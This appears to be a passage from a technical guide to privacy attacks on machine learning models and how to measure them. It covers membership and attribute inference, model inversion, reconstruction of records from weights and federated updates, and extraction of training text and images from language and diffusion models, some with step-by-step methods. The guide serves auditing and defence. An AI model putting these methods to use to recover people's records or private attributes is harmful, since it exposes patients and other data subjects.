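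An attacker can inflate this measure by deliberately guessing wrong on records that look like non-members'. Yeom and colleagues accept this, because an attacker who can do it must be able to detect membership. They also define an alternative that subtracts the success of the best possible guesser who has no access to the model. They prefer the original because the alternative also counts what the model has learned about the population.

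Overfitting increases attribute advantage, but so does having a field that affects the prediction by the right amount. Suppose the hidden field has two equally common values, and changing it shifts the prediction by τ. If the model's errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_train on training records and σ_new on new ones, then

attribute advantage = Φ(τ/2σ_train) − Φ(τ/2σ_new).

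Suppose the model's errors are typically 5 mg for training patients and 10 mg for new ones. If the gene shifts the dose by 1 mg, the attack is right for 54% of members and 52% of non-members, because the errors are much larger than the gene's effect. If it shifts the dose by 10 mg, the attack is right for 84% of members and 69% of non-members, an advantage of 15 points. At 50 mg, the attack is right for almost everyone in both groups. A field that strongly affects the output can therefore be easy to guess and still have almost no attribute advantage.

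### Turning one attack into the other

Yeom and colleagues also proved that each kind of attack can be used to build the other. An attacker with a good attribute inference attack can test whether Ms. K is a member by hiding one field of her record, running the attack, and answering "member" if it recovers the right value. The membership advantage of this test equals the attribute advantage of the original attack. So if no membership attack has an advantage against a model, no attribute attack does either. Differential privacy limits membership advantage, so it also limits attribute advantage.

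An attacker can also use a membership test to infer a hidden attribute. The attacker picks one of the attribute's m possible values at random, completes the record with it and runs the test. If the test returns "member", the attacker guesses that value. The attribute advantage is the membership advantage divided by m, so for a gene with three genotypes, a membership advantage of 0.3 gives an attribute advantage of 0.1. A better version tries all the values and chooses the most common one that passes the test. This beat the direct attack on the warfarin data. Neither version worked well on Netflix film ratings, where the attacker tried to guess whether a user had rated a particular film.

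### Survey answers and faces

Some models reveal much more about people in their training data than about other people. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked decision trees that users had published on BigML, a service for sharing models. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and the downloadable versions included the number of training respondents who had followed each path. An attacker who knows most of a person's answers can rule out the paths that don't match and weigh the rest by these counts to guess a missing answer.

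One tree came from a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. Among 332 respondents, the attack with path counts identified about 12 of the 57 who had said yes and wrongly flagged no one. Without the counts, it identified the same number but wrongly flagged two others. A larger survey asked about watching pornography. On that survey, the attack's precision was 100% with the counts and 39% without them, though it found at most 1% of those who had said yes. When the researchers trained their own trees on half the respondents, precision and recall were far higher for that half than for the other.

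They also used the name model inversion for a different attack, on face recognition. The models were trained on black-and-white photographs of 40 people, seven of each. The attacker knows a person's name and wants a picture of their face, which has about 10,300 pixels, too many to try every combination. The attacker starts with a blank image and uses gradient descent to change the pixels, instead of the model's weights, until the model gives the named person a high confidence score. Online workers tried to use the resulting images to pick the person out of a line-up. With images from the simplest model, they were right more than 80% of the time, and the most skilled workers nearly 95%. They did worse with images from the other two models, though still much better than chance.

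The search that produces these face images looks for an input that the model strongly associates with a label, and it does not favour any one of the seven photographs. The result resembles the person because every photograph with that label shows the same face. In a pneumonia model, thousands of patients share a label, so the same search would at best produce a pattern typical of pneumonia. The face images still disclose something that depends on the person's data, because the search needs a label for that person, and a model trained without their photographs has none. But the images are not copies of training photographs, and they are not evidence that an attacker can recover a particular record.

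Later work produced stronger attacks of this kind. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) described earlier attempts on neural networks as unconvincing and reported high success rates against deep neural networks.

### Comparing the attack with imputation

Attribute advantage doesn't show whether the attacker needed the model. Someone with a few thousand similar records could use them to fill in the missing field, which statisticians call imputation. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attackers who had a model with attackers who had the same outside data but no model.

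One study trained neural networks on 50,000 records from each of two datasets. The Texas hospital model predicted surgical procedures, and the census model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000. When the attacker had plenty of outside data, the best existing black-box attack guessed patients' ethnicity correctly 74% of the time, compared with 72% for imputation and 72% for always giving the most common answer. For race in the census data, the figures were 83%, 82% and 78%. Some published attacks did much worse than always giving the most common answer, partly because they ignored base rates.

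Overall accuracy can hide the risk to minorities, so Jayaraman and Evans also had each attacker pick, from 10,000 training records, the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic (28% of the Texas patients) or Asian (6% of the census records). The table shows the percentage of picks that were correct, by the number of outside records the attacker had.

| Attacker | Texas, 5,000 | Texas, 500 | Texas, 50 | Census, 5,000 | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
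|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Model's confidence scores | 28% | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Confidence scores and imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| Model's internals | 49% | 52% | 47% | 85% | 82% | 67% |
| Internals and imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% | 87% | 85% | 73% |

The confidence scores alone were no better than picking people at random, and combining them with imputation usually gave gains within the margin of error. The attack on the model's internals did better. The attacker took outside records of known ethnicity, set everyone's ethnicity to Hispanic, and ran the records through the network. Some neurons (the network's internal units) responded more strongly to patients who really were Hispanic, and the attacker used the ten most informative to score the target records. With 5,000 outside records, this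 attack did not reliably improve on imputation. With 500 or 50, it clearly did, so the network's weights substituted for data the attacker lacked.

The size of that benefit depends on how good the imputation is. On the census data, imputation did worse with 500 records than with 50, which suggests that the method used the 500 poorly. A better imputer might have narrowed the gap between 25% and 82%.

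The attack on internals worked about as well on people outside the training data. Jayaraman and Evans removed about 39 Hispanic patients whom this attack had identified and imputation had missed, then retrained the Texas model without them. About 23 of them were still exposed. Differentially private training with ε = 1 didn't help. Against the private Texas model, 49% of the attack's picks were correct among members and 48% among non-members, an advantage of one point by Yeom and colleagues' measure. But with only 50 outside records, the same attack beat imputation by 22 points.

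Fredrikson and colleagues had found that differential privacy did protect the warfarin patients' genes when ε was 1 or less. The two results are compatible. With only a few thousand patients, the noise needed for such a small ε probably obscured the relationship between gene and dose that the attacker exploited. The noise also made the model worse at predicting doses. In simulated clinical trials, private models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by up to 26% compared with standard fixed starting doses.

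### Whether a guess about anyone is a breach

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in 2016 to treating such results as privacy violations. Jayaraman and Evans summarise his argument as saying that statistical inference is just science. On this view, a model that links warfarin doses to genes is like the studies that linked Mr. S's smoking to cancer. The same dispute arose over the 2020 US census, when experts in differential privacy wrote *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* in response to a paper on how the census's privacy protections affected redistricting.

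Jayaraman and Evans accept the objection when the relevant patterns are already public, because an attacker could then make the same guesses without the model. But they argue that when the patterns are not public, a hospital that releases a model may give outsiders their only good way to guess a patient's ethnicity or HIV status. A person harmed by a correct guess doesn't care whether it came from their own record or from other people's. Jayaraman and Evans also point out that people can protect themselves against leakage from their own records by withholding them, but not against a pattern learned from everyone else. The hospital would instead have to restrict access to the model or limit what it discloses.

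The disagreement matters less if the tester knows what decision the test is for. Comparing members with non-members shows the hospital what Ms. K risks by contributing her record. Comparing the attack with imputation shows it the risk that releasing the model poses to all its patients and to people who were never its patients. McSherry's objection is to presenting the second risk as though it were the first, and it doesn't show that the second is harmless.

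### Synthetic data and language models

Both comparisons also work when an organisation releases artificial records instead of a model. The attacker trains an imputer on the artificial records and uses it to fill in real people's missing fields. The tester measures the imputer's success on people in the original data and on people held out of it, then compares both results with those of an imputer trained on other available data.

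A language model can infer personal attributes from text the attacker supplies, even if nothing by the person who wrote it was in the training data. For example, if someone writes online about collecting their pension on a freezing July morning, a model given that post may guess that the writer is elderly and lives in the southern hemisphere. Removing a person's writing from the training data won't prevent such guesses, which can harm people by making them easier to profile. To measure leakage from the training data, a tester has to ask about the person without supplying the revealing text, and compare the answers with those of a model trained without any documents about that person.

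## Reconstructing records from model weights and training updates

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover a whole record instead of one missing field. Language models sometimes output passages of their training text, so an attacker can search that output for records. A pneumonia classifier returns only a diagnosis, so an attacker who wants Ms. K's X-ray has to reconstruct it from the model's weights, or from the updates that hospitals exchange while training a shared model.

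### Deciding whether a reconstruction succeeded

A recovered X-ray will rarely match the original in every pixel, so the tester has to choose a distance measure and a threshold below which the attack counts as successful. The threshold should reflect how well someone could do without the model. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, used the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. For each target image, they also found the most similar image that the attacker already had. The error of these closest images averaged 0.0232 for handwritten digits and 0.0291 for CIFAR-10 photographs. A reconstruction with a lower error than the closest image must contain information from the model.

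Pixel error doesn't always reflect how harmful a reconstruction is. A reconstructed photograph of a car may have the wrong background and still reveal the licence plate. Balle and colleagues therefore treat the error measure and the threshold as policy choices, which depend on how much leakage would significantly harm the person.

### Knowing every record but one

Balle and colleagues study an informed adversary, who has the model's weights, its training algorithm and every training record except the target. A real attacker is unlikely to know 49,999 of the 50,000 patient records in a training set. They chose this adversary because differential privacy is meant to protect against it, and because a defence that stops it will also stop weaker attackers.

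This attacker needs only arithmetic to reconstruct a record from a simple model. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each field by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. Its error on a record is the predicted probability minus the true label (0 or 1). If the hospital trains one until it fully converges, the errors add up to zero over all the records, and so do the errors multiplied by any field. The attacker computes both sums for the 49,999 known patients. If the errors add up to −0.4, Ms. K's error must be 0.4. If the errors multiplied by age add up to −26, her error multiplied by her age must be 26, so her age is 26 / 0.4 = 65. The same division gives every other field, whether or not the model overfits.

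Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained another network to undo the training.

1. The attacker gathers records similar to the target and adds them to the known records one at a time, training a shadow model each time.
2. The attacker trains a reconstructor network, which takes a shadow model's weights as input and learns to output the record that the attacker had added.
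3. The attacker feeds the target model's weights to the reconstructor, which outputs a guess at the missing record.

The table gives the average error over 1,000 target images for each dataset. An attack succeeds if its error is below the error in the first row.

| Setting | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
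| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the model's output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Target model uses ReLU, a common type of neuron | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker does not know the model's initial weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The models were small, with about 8,000 and 55,000 weights, and the attacker needed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 shadow models to beat the baseline. The digit classifier's accuracy on training and new images differed by less than one percentage point, so a small generalisation gap did not prevent reconstruction.

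The attack depends heavily on knowing the random initial weights. Even training 5 million shadow models, with 500 different initializations for each added record, did not compensate for lacking them. A hospital that keeps its initial weights secret therefore gains some protection, but a hospital that adapts a public model does not, because anyone can download the weights it started from.

Differentially private training also stopped the attack on the digit classifier, even at large values of ε that barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. At small values of ε, the reconstructor produced clear images of the wrong digits, so the clarity of a reconstruction is not evidence that it is correct.

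### Solving for the training images

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered images from a classifier's weights without knowing any of its training records. Their attack relies on a theorem about networks that sort records into two classes. If training continues long after the network classifies every training record correctly, its weights θ approach, up to an overall scale, a sum of contributions from individual records:

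θ = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ

Here yᵢ is the class of record i, either +1 or −1, and gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on that record. The multiplier λᵢ is never negative, and is zero except for records on the margin, which the network classifies least confidently.

The attacker starts with random images and adjusts them and their multipliers until the sum matches the actual weights. This could work because a large network gives more equations than unknowns. The network in the main experiment had about 4.1 million weights, and its 500 training photographs contained about 1.5 million pixel values.

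Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of recognisable photographs from a network that classified images as animals or vehicles with 77.6% accuracy on new images. But they ran the attack 100 times, with 1,000 candidate images each time, and picked out the best by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker without those images would need another way to find the few dozen good reconstructions among 100,000 candidates. The attack also worked less well as the training set grew, and the researchers had not made it work on convolutional networks, a standard type for images. Later researchers extended it to more classes and to adapted pretrained models, but *ImpMIA* (2025) describes all these attacks as limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly simple networks.

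The equation can also have wrong solutions. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Prior, No Leakage* that two records of the same class that activate the same neurons can be replaced by their weighted average without changing the sum. The attacker then recovers a blend of two patients' X-rays. One record can also be replaced by two that never existed. If the training records leave some direction of the data space unused, as digit images do with their always-black corners, wrong solutions exist at any distance from the real data.

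An attacker who knows something about the data, such as the valid range of pixel values, can rule out many of these solutions. When Refael and colleagues shifted all the training pixels by a secret amount, the reconstructions degraded into averages of several images and then failed. They suggest this shift as a defence but acknowledge that an attacker might work out the range from the model. They also argue that longer training makes reconstruction harder for attackers without prior knowledge. Haim and colleagues, whose attacker knew the pixel range, found that longer training improved the reconstructions.

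*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) guarantees that reconstruction will succeed for an attacker who knows how much each weight changed during training. It assumes the developer scaled every record to the same length.

### Recovering records from shared updates

In federated learning, each hospital computes an update from its own patients' records and sends it to a central server, which averages the updates and returns the new model. Records are much easier to reconstruct from an update than from the final weights alone, because the update depends on a few records instead of the whole training history.

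An update computed from a single record can reveal that record exactly. In a fully connected layer, where every input feeds every neuron, the gradient for each weight is an error term multiplied by an input value, and the gradient for the neuron's constant is the error term alone. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the input value, as in the logistic regression example. With several records in the batch, the layer's gradient is only a combination of their inputs. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this structure to improve image reconstructions.

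Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker starts with random data, computes the gradient it would produce and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the real one. Geiping and colleagues improved the matching in 2020 and adapted it to FedAvg, the usual protocol, in which each hospital takes several training steps and sends only the total change. Their attacker simulates all those steps for each guess. *AGIC* (2022) points out that this takes more computation as the number of steps grows, and that the attacker may not know which labels belong to which batch. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) instead approximates the weights' path between their known start and end values.

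Text is harder to recover this way because an attacker cannot change one word gradually into another, as they can with pixel values. Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues' *DAGER* (2024) instead tests words directly. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient of the first attention layer is built from the embeddings in the batch. The attacker checks which tokens in the vocabulary could have contributed to the gradient, then uses later layers to help assemble them into sentences. The method can recover batches of up to 128 sentences almost exactly. It fails when the batch has as many tokens as an embedding has numbers, because the gradient can then contain every possible direction and every token passes the check.

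Many developers now freeze the language model and train only small added modules, called adapters. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, showed that the server can still recover a client's text from adapter updates. In batches of up to 128 sentences, the recovered text scored above 99 out of 100 for overlap with the original words and word pairs. Their attack covers one common adapter design. Adding noise was a better defence than deleting small gradient values, but it seriously damaged the model. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers data from LoRA, another common way of training a few added weights, but its attacker first tampers with the pretrained model. *TIGER* (2026) notes that clients may detect tampering if they can inspect the model.

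These attacks assume that the server sees each hospital's update separately. Secure aggregation prevents this by adding random masks that cancel out in the total, so the server learns only the sum. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) says that secure aggregation easily defeats the earlier matching attacks, which can reconstruct only about a dozen records even without it.

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (November 2026) recovered text from the average itself. Their attacker is an ordinary participant, such as one of the hospitals.

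1. The attacker compares the shared model before and after a round, works out the average update and subtracts their own contribution.
2. The attacker lists the tokens that the other participants used. In models with a separate input table, only the rows for those tokens change.
3. The attacker builds candidate sentences from these tokens, choosing each next token by how well it fits the gradient and how natural it sounds.
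4. The attacker computes the gradient that each candidate would produce and accepts the sentence if that gradient appears in the update at a consistent strength.
5. The attacker subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients and searches again in what remains.

In one test, the averaged update came from four participants with 32 short film-review sentences each. Together, the sentences had about 2.7 times as many tokens as DAGER's limit for that model. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes recovered another 49, with no false recoveries. In the best result beyond the limit, the attack recovered 80.2% of the sentences. Secure aggregation would not stop this attack, because the attack starts from the average that every participant receives.

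The attack's recovery approaches zero as the average covers more text. In emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. The full method works only on models with a particular layer design, such as Pythia and GPT-J. DP-SGD limits the size of the gradients and adds random noise. Limiting their size made no difference, but adding noise reduced the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero at every noise level tested.

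### Images that a generator reproduces

Attackers can extract training images more directly from image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a caption. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) attacked Stable Diffusion, which had trained on 160 million images. They counted a training image as extracted if a generated image was at most 0.15 away from it on a distance scale from 0 to 1. A recognisable new picture of Barack Obama did not count because it was more than 0.3 away from every training image.

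The attacker knows the captions of some training images but has no copies of the images for comparison. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each. Different random starting points normally produce different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to each other. This membership test needs only the generator's output.

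Sharma and Martiniani (2026) report in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* that the attack extracted 94 images by the strict measure and 109 by eye. The strict count is about one image for every 3,700 of the captions most likely to work, so it is little guide to the risk for a picture that appears once in the training data. Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 smaller models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recovered 1,280 of its 50,000 images, but they found the matches by searching the training set.

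Later attacks need less computation or less knowledge. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images from newer systems, including Midjourney v4. Some were copies of a template in which only part varied, and these appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Sharma and Martiniani's attack needs no captions. It repeatedly adds noise to a picture and uses Stable Diffusion to remove it, for thousands of cycles. The picture often settles into an image that the model keeps restoring. Many of these images were memorised, such as furnished rooms that online shops reuse to display different artworks.

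### What differential privacy guarantees against reconstruction

Balle and colleagues also derived a mathematical limit that holds for any reconstruction attack. They call a training algorithm (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attacker can get within distance η of the missing record with a probability above γ. The limit depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. Let κ be the chance that the best guess succeeds without the model. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then

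γ ≤ κ · e^ε.

If the hospital trains without Ms. K's record, the model contains nothing from it, so the attacker's chance of guessing it correctly is at most κ. Adding her record can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a correct guess, by at most e^ε.

Suppose her record contains a four-digit PIN and all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the attacker's chance of recovering the PIN is at most 2,981/10,000, or about 30%. For a random nine-digit number, the limit is 2,981 in a billion, or about 3 in a million. The table compares these limits with the best possible accuracy of a membership test when membership and non-membership are equally likely beforehand.

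| Attacker's goal | Chance without the model | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 4 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 50% | 73% | 98% | 99.97% |
| Four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 5 in 100 million | 3 in a million |

The same ε can allow near-certain membership inference and still make it extremely unlikely that an attacker recovers a long random secret, because membership has only two possible values while a random nine-digit number has a billion.

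The protection shrinks if the secret is easier to guess than it looks. If the attacker already knows five of the nine digits, only 10,000 possibilities remain and the limit is 30% again. If one patient in 20 chose 1234 as a PIN, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Repeating the secret also weakens the protection. If the nine-digit number appears in two of Ms. K's records, the relevant ε is 16 and the limit rises to about 0.9%.

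DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which adds to the limit. With δ = 0.00001, the limit for the nine-digit number at ε = 8 rises from 3 to 13 in a million. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, obtained tighter limits by working directly with the noise that the algorithm adds. They show that the chance of reconstruction is at most the highest TPR that any membership test on the training updates could reach at an FPR of κ. If every step uses all the records, this is

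γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ),

where T is the number of steps and σ is the amount of noise relative to the maximum gradient length. It is the same formula as for the TPR of LiRA on a single record. For ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, √T/σ is about 1.67, which lowers the limit for the PIN from 30% to about 2%.

To see whether the limit was close to what an attacker could achieve, Hayes and colleagues built an attack for someone who sees every noisy update, knows all the other records and has ten candidates for the missing one, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The attacker subtracts the known records' gradients from each update and picks the candidate whose gradients best match the remainder. With ε = 4 and 100 steps, the attack succeeded 32% of the time when each step used 99% of the records, compared with a limit of about 35%. When each step used 1% of the records, with the noise adjusted to keep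 ε at 4, it succeeded 15% of the time, compared with a limit of about 20%. Training runs with the same ε can therefore differ considerably in how well they resist reconstruction, so a developer should calculate the limit from the run's settings.

Reconstruction was much harder without a shortlist. An attacker with the same updates who tried to recover a whole image began to do well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

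Protecting against reconstruction alone can reduce accuracy much less than protecting against membership inference. Hayes and colleagues adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 images, and the resulting classifiers were 62% accurate at ε = 1, 89% at ε = 10 and 94% without privacy protection. An organisation whose membership list is already public might reasonably choose ε = 10, which would still keep the chance of recovering a random nine-digit number to about 3 in 100,000. That would be a poor choice for the immunotherapy model, where membership alone reveals that a person has cancer.

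## Extracting training text from language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, so an attacker may be able to obtain a training passage by prompting it, with no access to its weights or updates. Much of ordinary language is predictable, so a good model often produces the same words as a document it never saw. A match with the training data is therefore evidence of memorisation only if the model would probably not have produced those words without training on that passage.

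### Planting a secret and measuring its exposure

Testers can avoid this problem by planting a secret that nobody could predict. Nicholas Carlini, who later led the work on LiRA, introduced the method with other co-authors in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). Suppose the hospital trains a language model on discharge letters so that it can help doctors draft new ones. Before training, the tester adds a sentence that gives a patient's reference number as nine random digits. After training, the tester computes the model's loss on that sentence and on the same sentence with every other nine-digit number, then ranks the numbers from lowest loss to highest. The planted number's exposure is

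exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

There are a billion possible numbers, so a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of about 30 bits, and an attacker who searches for the most probable number will recover it. A rank of 1,000 gives an exposure of about 20 bits. If the model had learned nothing about the planted number, every rank would be equally likely, and the chance of an exposure of 10 bits or more would be about one in 1,000. Scoring a billion sentences takes too long, so testers estimate the rank from a random sample.

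The unused numbers make an ideal comparison because the tester chose the planted number at random from the same set. But exposure doesn't show whether the model will reproduce the real letters, which have no ready-made set of equally likely alternatives. Choosing canaries for fine-tuned models raises further problems, which the section on auditing within a single training run covers.

### The standard test

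In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. They generated hundreds of thousands of passages, used membership tests to pick out 1,800 that might be training text, and found that 604 of them were. Some contained people's names and contact details. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work, which found that larger models reproduce more of their training data and that repeated passages are easier to extract.

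The GPT-2 attack is now mainly of historical interest. It found only the training text that the model happened to generate, so it couldn't measure how much of the training data the model had memorised. The standard test starts from the training data instead.

1. The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document.
2. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, as a prompt.
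3. The model continues the text by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.
4. The tester counts the passage as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the original, called the suffix, exactly.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, describe two ways this test undercounts memorisation. It misses copies that differ from the original by a word or two, and it checks only one of the many continuations the model could produce.

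### The probability of extraction per attempt

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring the probability that the model produces the suffix in a single attempt, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of the 50 correct tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The standard test would still count this passage as extracted, because the correct token is always the most probable one.

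A tester with access to the token probabilities doesn't need to generate anything. The tester runs the original passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens. If the result is p, the probability that the suffix appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A suffix with a probability of 1% per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 attempts.

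Cooper, Lemley and colleagues prompted Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model, with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced text that nearly matched the original, so the standard test failed. But the exact suffix had a probability of 14.3%, meaning the model produces it about once in every seven attempts. Together, the exact suffix and two near-copies had a probability of 35.8%.

A 50-token suffix has more than a trillion versions that differ from it by at most two tokens, so counting every near-copy is impractical. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead use a search that keeps the most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that nearly match the original. The total is a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-copy, because the search may miss some. The search takes about as much computation as generating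 20 samples. The method raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

The standard test assumes that a model generates text from left to right, but diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens over several steps, in varying order. Luo and colleagues extended the probability measure to these models and found that filling in fewer tokens per step made exact copies of training text more likely. In a matched test on personal information, the diffusion models leaked less than conventional ones.

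### Comparing with text the model never saw

All these measures can count text as memorised when it wasn't. In an extreme case, the tester pastes a training passage into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Most good models will do so, but they will also repeat a passage that wasn't in their training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, showed that a published method has the same flaw. The method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. They used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The method also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

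Some researchers argue that text counts as extracted only if the model produces it more readily than comparable text it can't have seen. They set the threshold for this difference with a conformal test, based on the scores of unseen text.

1. The tester chooses the candidates, which are passages known or suspected to be in the training data.
2. The tester collects N control passages that were not in the training data but match the candidates in source, format and length. For Wikipedia, these could be entries written after the model's training data ended.
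3. The tester fixes the prompts, the decoding method and the score, and applies them identically to candidates and controls.
4. The tester chooses a false-positive rate α, multiplies it by N + 1 and rounds down to get a whole number K. The threshold is the Kth highest score among the controls.
5. If a candidate scores above the threshold, the tester concludes that the model memorised it. Otherwise, the tester draws no conclusion.

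Suppose the hospital has 999 control letters and chooses a false-positive rate of 1%. K is then 10, and the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. If Ms. K's letter was not in the training data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Unlike LiRA, the test doesn't require scores to follow a Gaussian distribution. The lowest false-positive rate it can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), or 0.1% with 999 controls.

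This guarantee applies to each passage separately. A tester who checks 100,000 unseen passages at a 1% false positive rate should expect about 1,000 false claims. The guarantee also depends on how well the controls match the candidates, and good controls don't always exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to compare his stories with recent mysteries by other writers and report that they did so. Controls can also contain old text, such as a quotation from a book in the training data. This usually makes the test stricter, because the quotation may get a high score and raise the threshold.

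A passage that clears the threshold was probably in the training data, so the conformal test is also a membership test. But how easily a model reproduces a passage is a poor predictor of whether ordinary membership attacks will detect it (see the next section).

### How often short matches mislead

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ended, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt contained 50 tokens, and the model had to produce the next 10 or 50.

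| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate set by the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Training passages memorised, using probabilities at a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of training passages, and the false-positive rate on controls was about 24% as high. Without controls, the whole 7.54% would have looked like memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

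The last row uses the probability of each suffix instead of a single greedy continuation, and subtracts the expected false positives. By this measure, short suffixes show less memorisation than long ones, although the model reproduced them ten times as often. Many unseen 10-token suffixes are highly predictable, so a training suffix needed a probability of about 95% to stand out. For 50-token suffixes, about 9 in a million was enough.

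### Memorised books

A copyright case usually concerns one particular book, not a random sample from a population of similar books, so no false-positive rate applies. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore compared each book with a single control. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has made public, on four books from Books3, a collection of pirated books in the model's training data. Each control was a book by the same author, published after the training cutoff. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series.

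They computed the probability of every overlapping 50-token stretch of both books, given the 50 tokens before it. They used the highest probability in the control book as the threshold for the older one. They first removed quotations of older text from the controls, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Each is a product of 50 token probabilities, so they correspond to typical probabilities of about 29% to 38% per token. Passages above the thresholds covered 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. One control book is a weak basis for a threshold, since another might contain a more predictable passage. But raising each threshold 100,000-fold only reduced the first three figures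 to 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%, so most of the evidence doesn't depend on the threshold's exact value.

Much of this memorised text would never appear in practice. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. This would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts per second. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it clears the threshold and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if each copy may differ by up to five tokens.

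Some books are much easier to extract than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Lemley, Cooper and colleagues studied 13 models in 2025 and extracted substantial parts of some books. The models had not memorised most books to this extent, but Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening.

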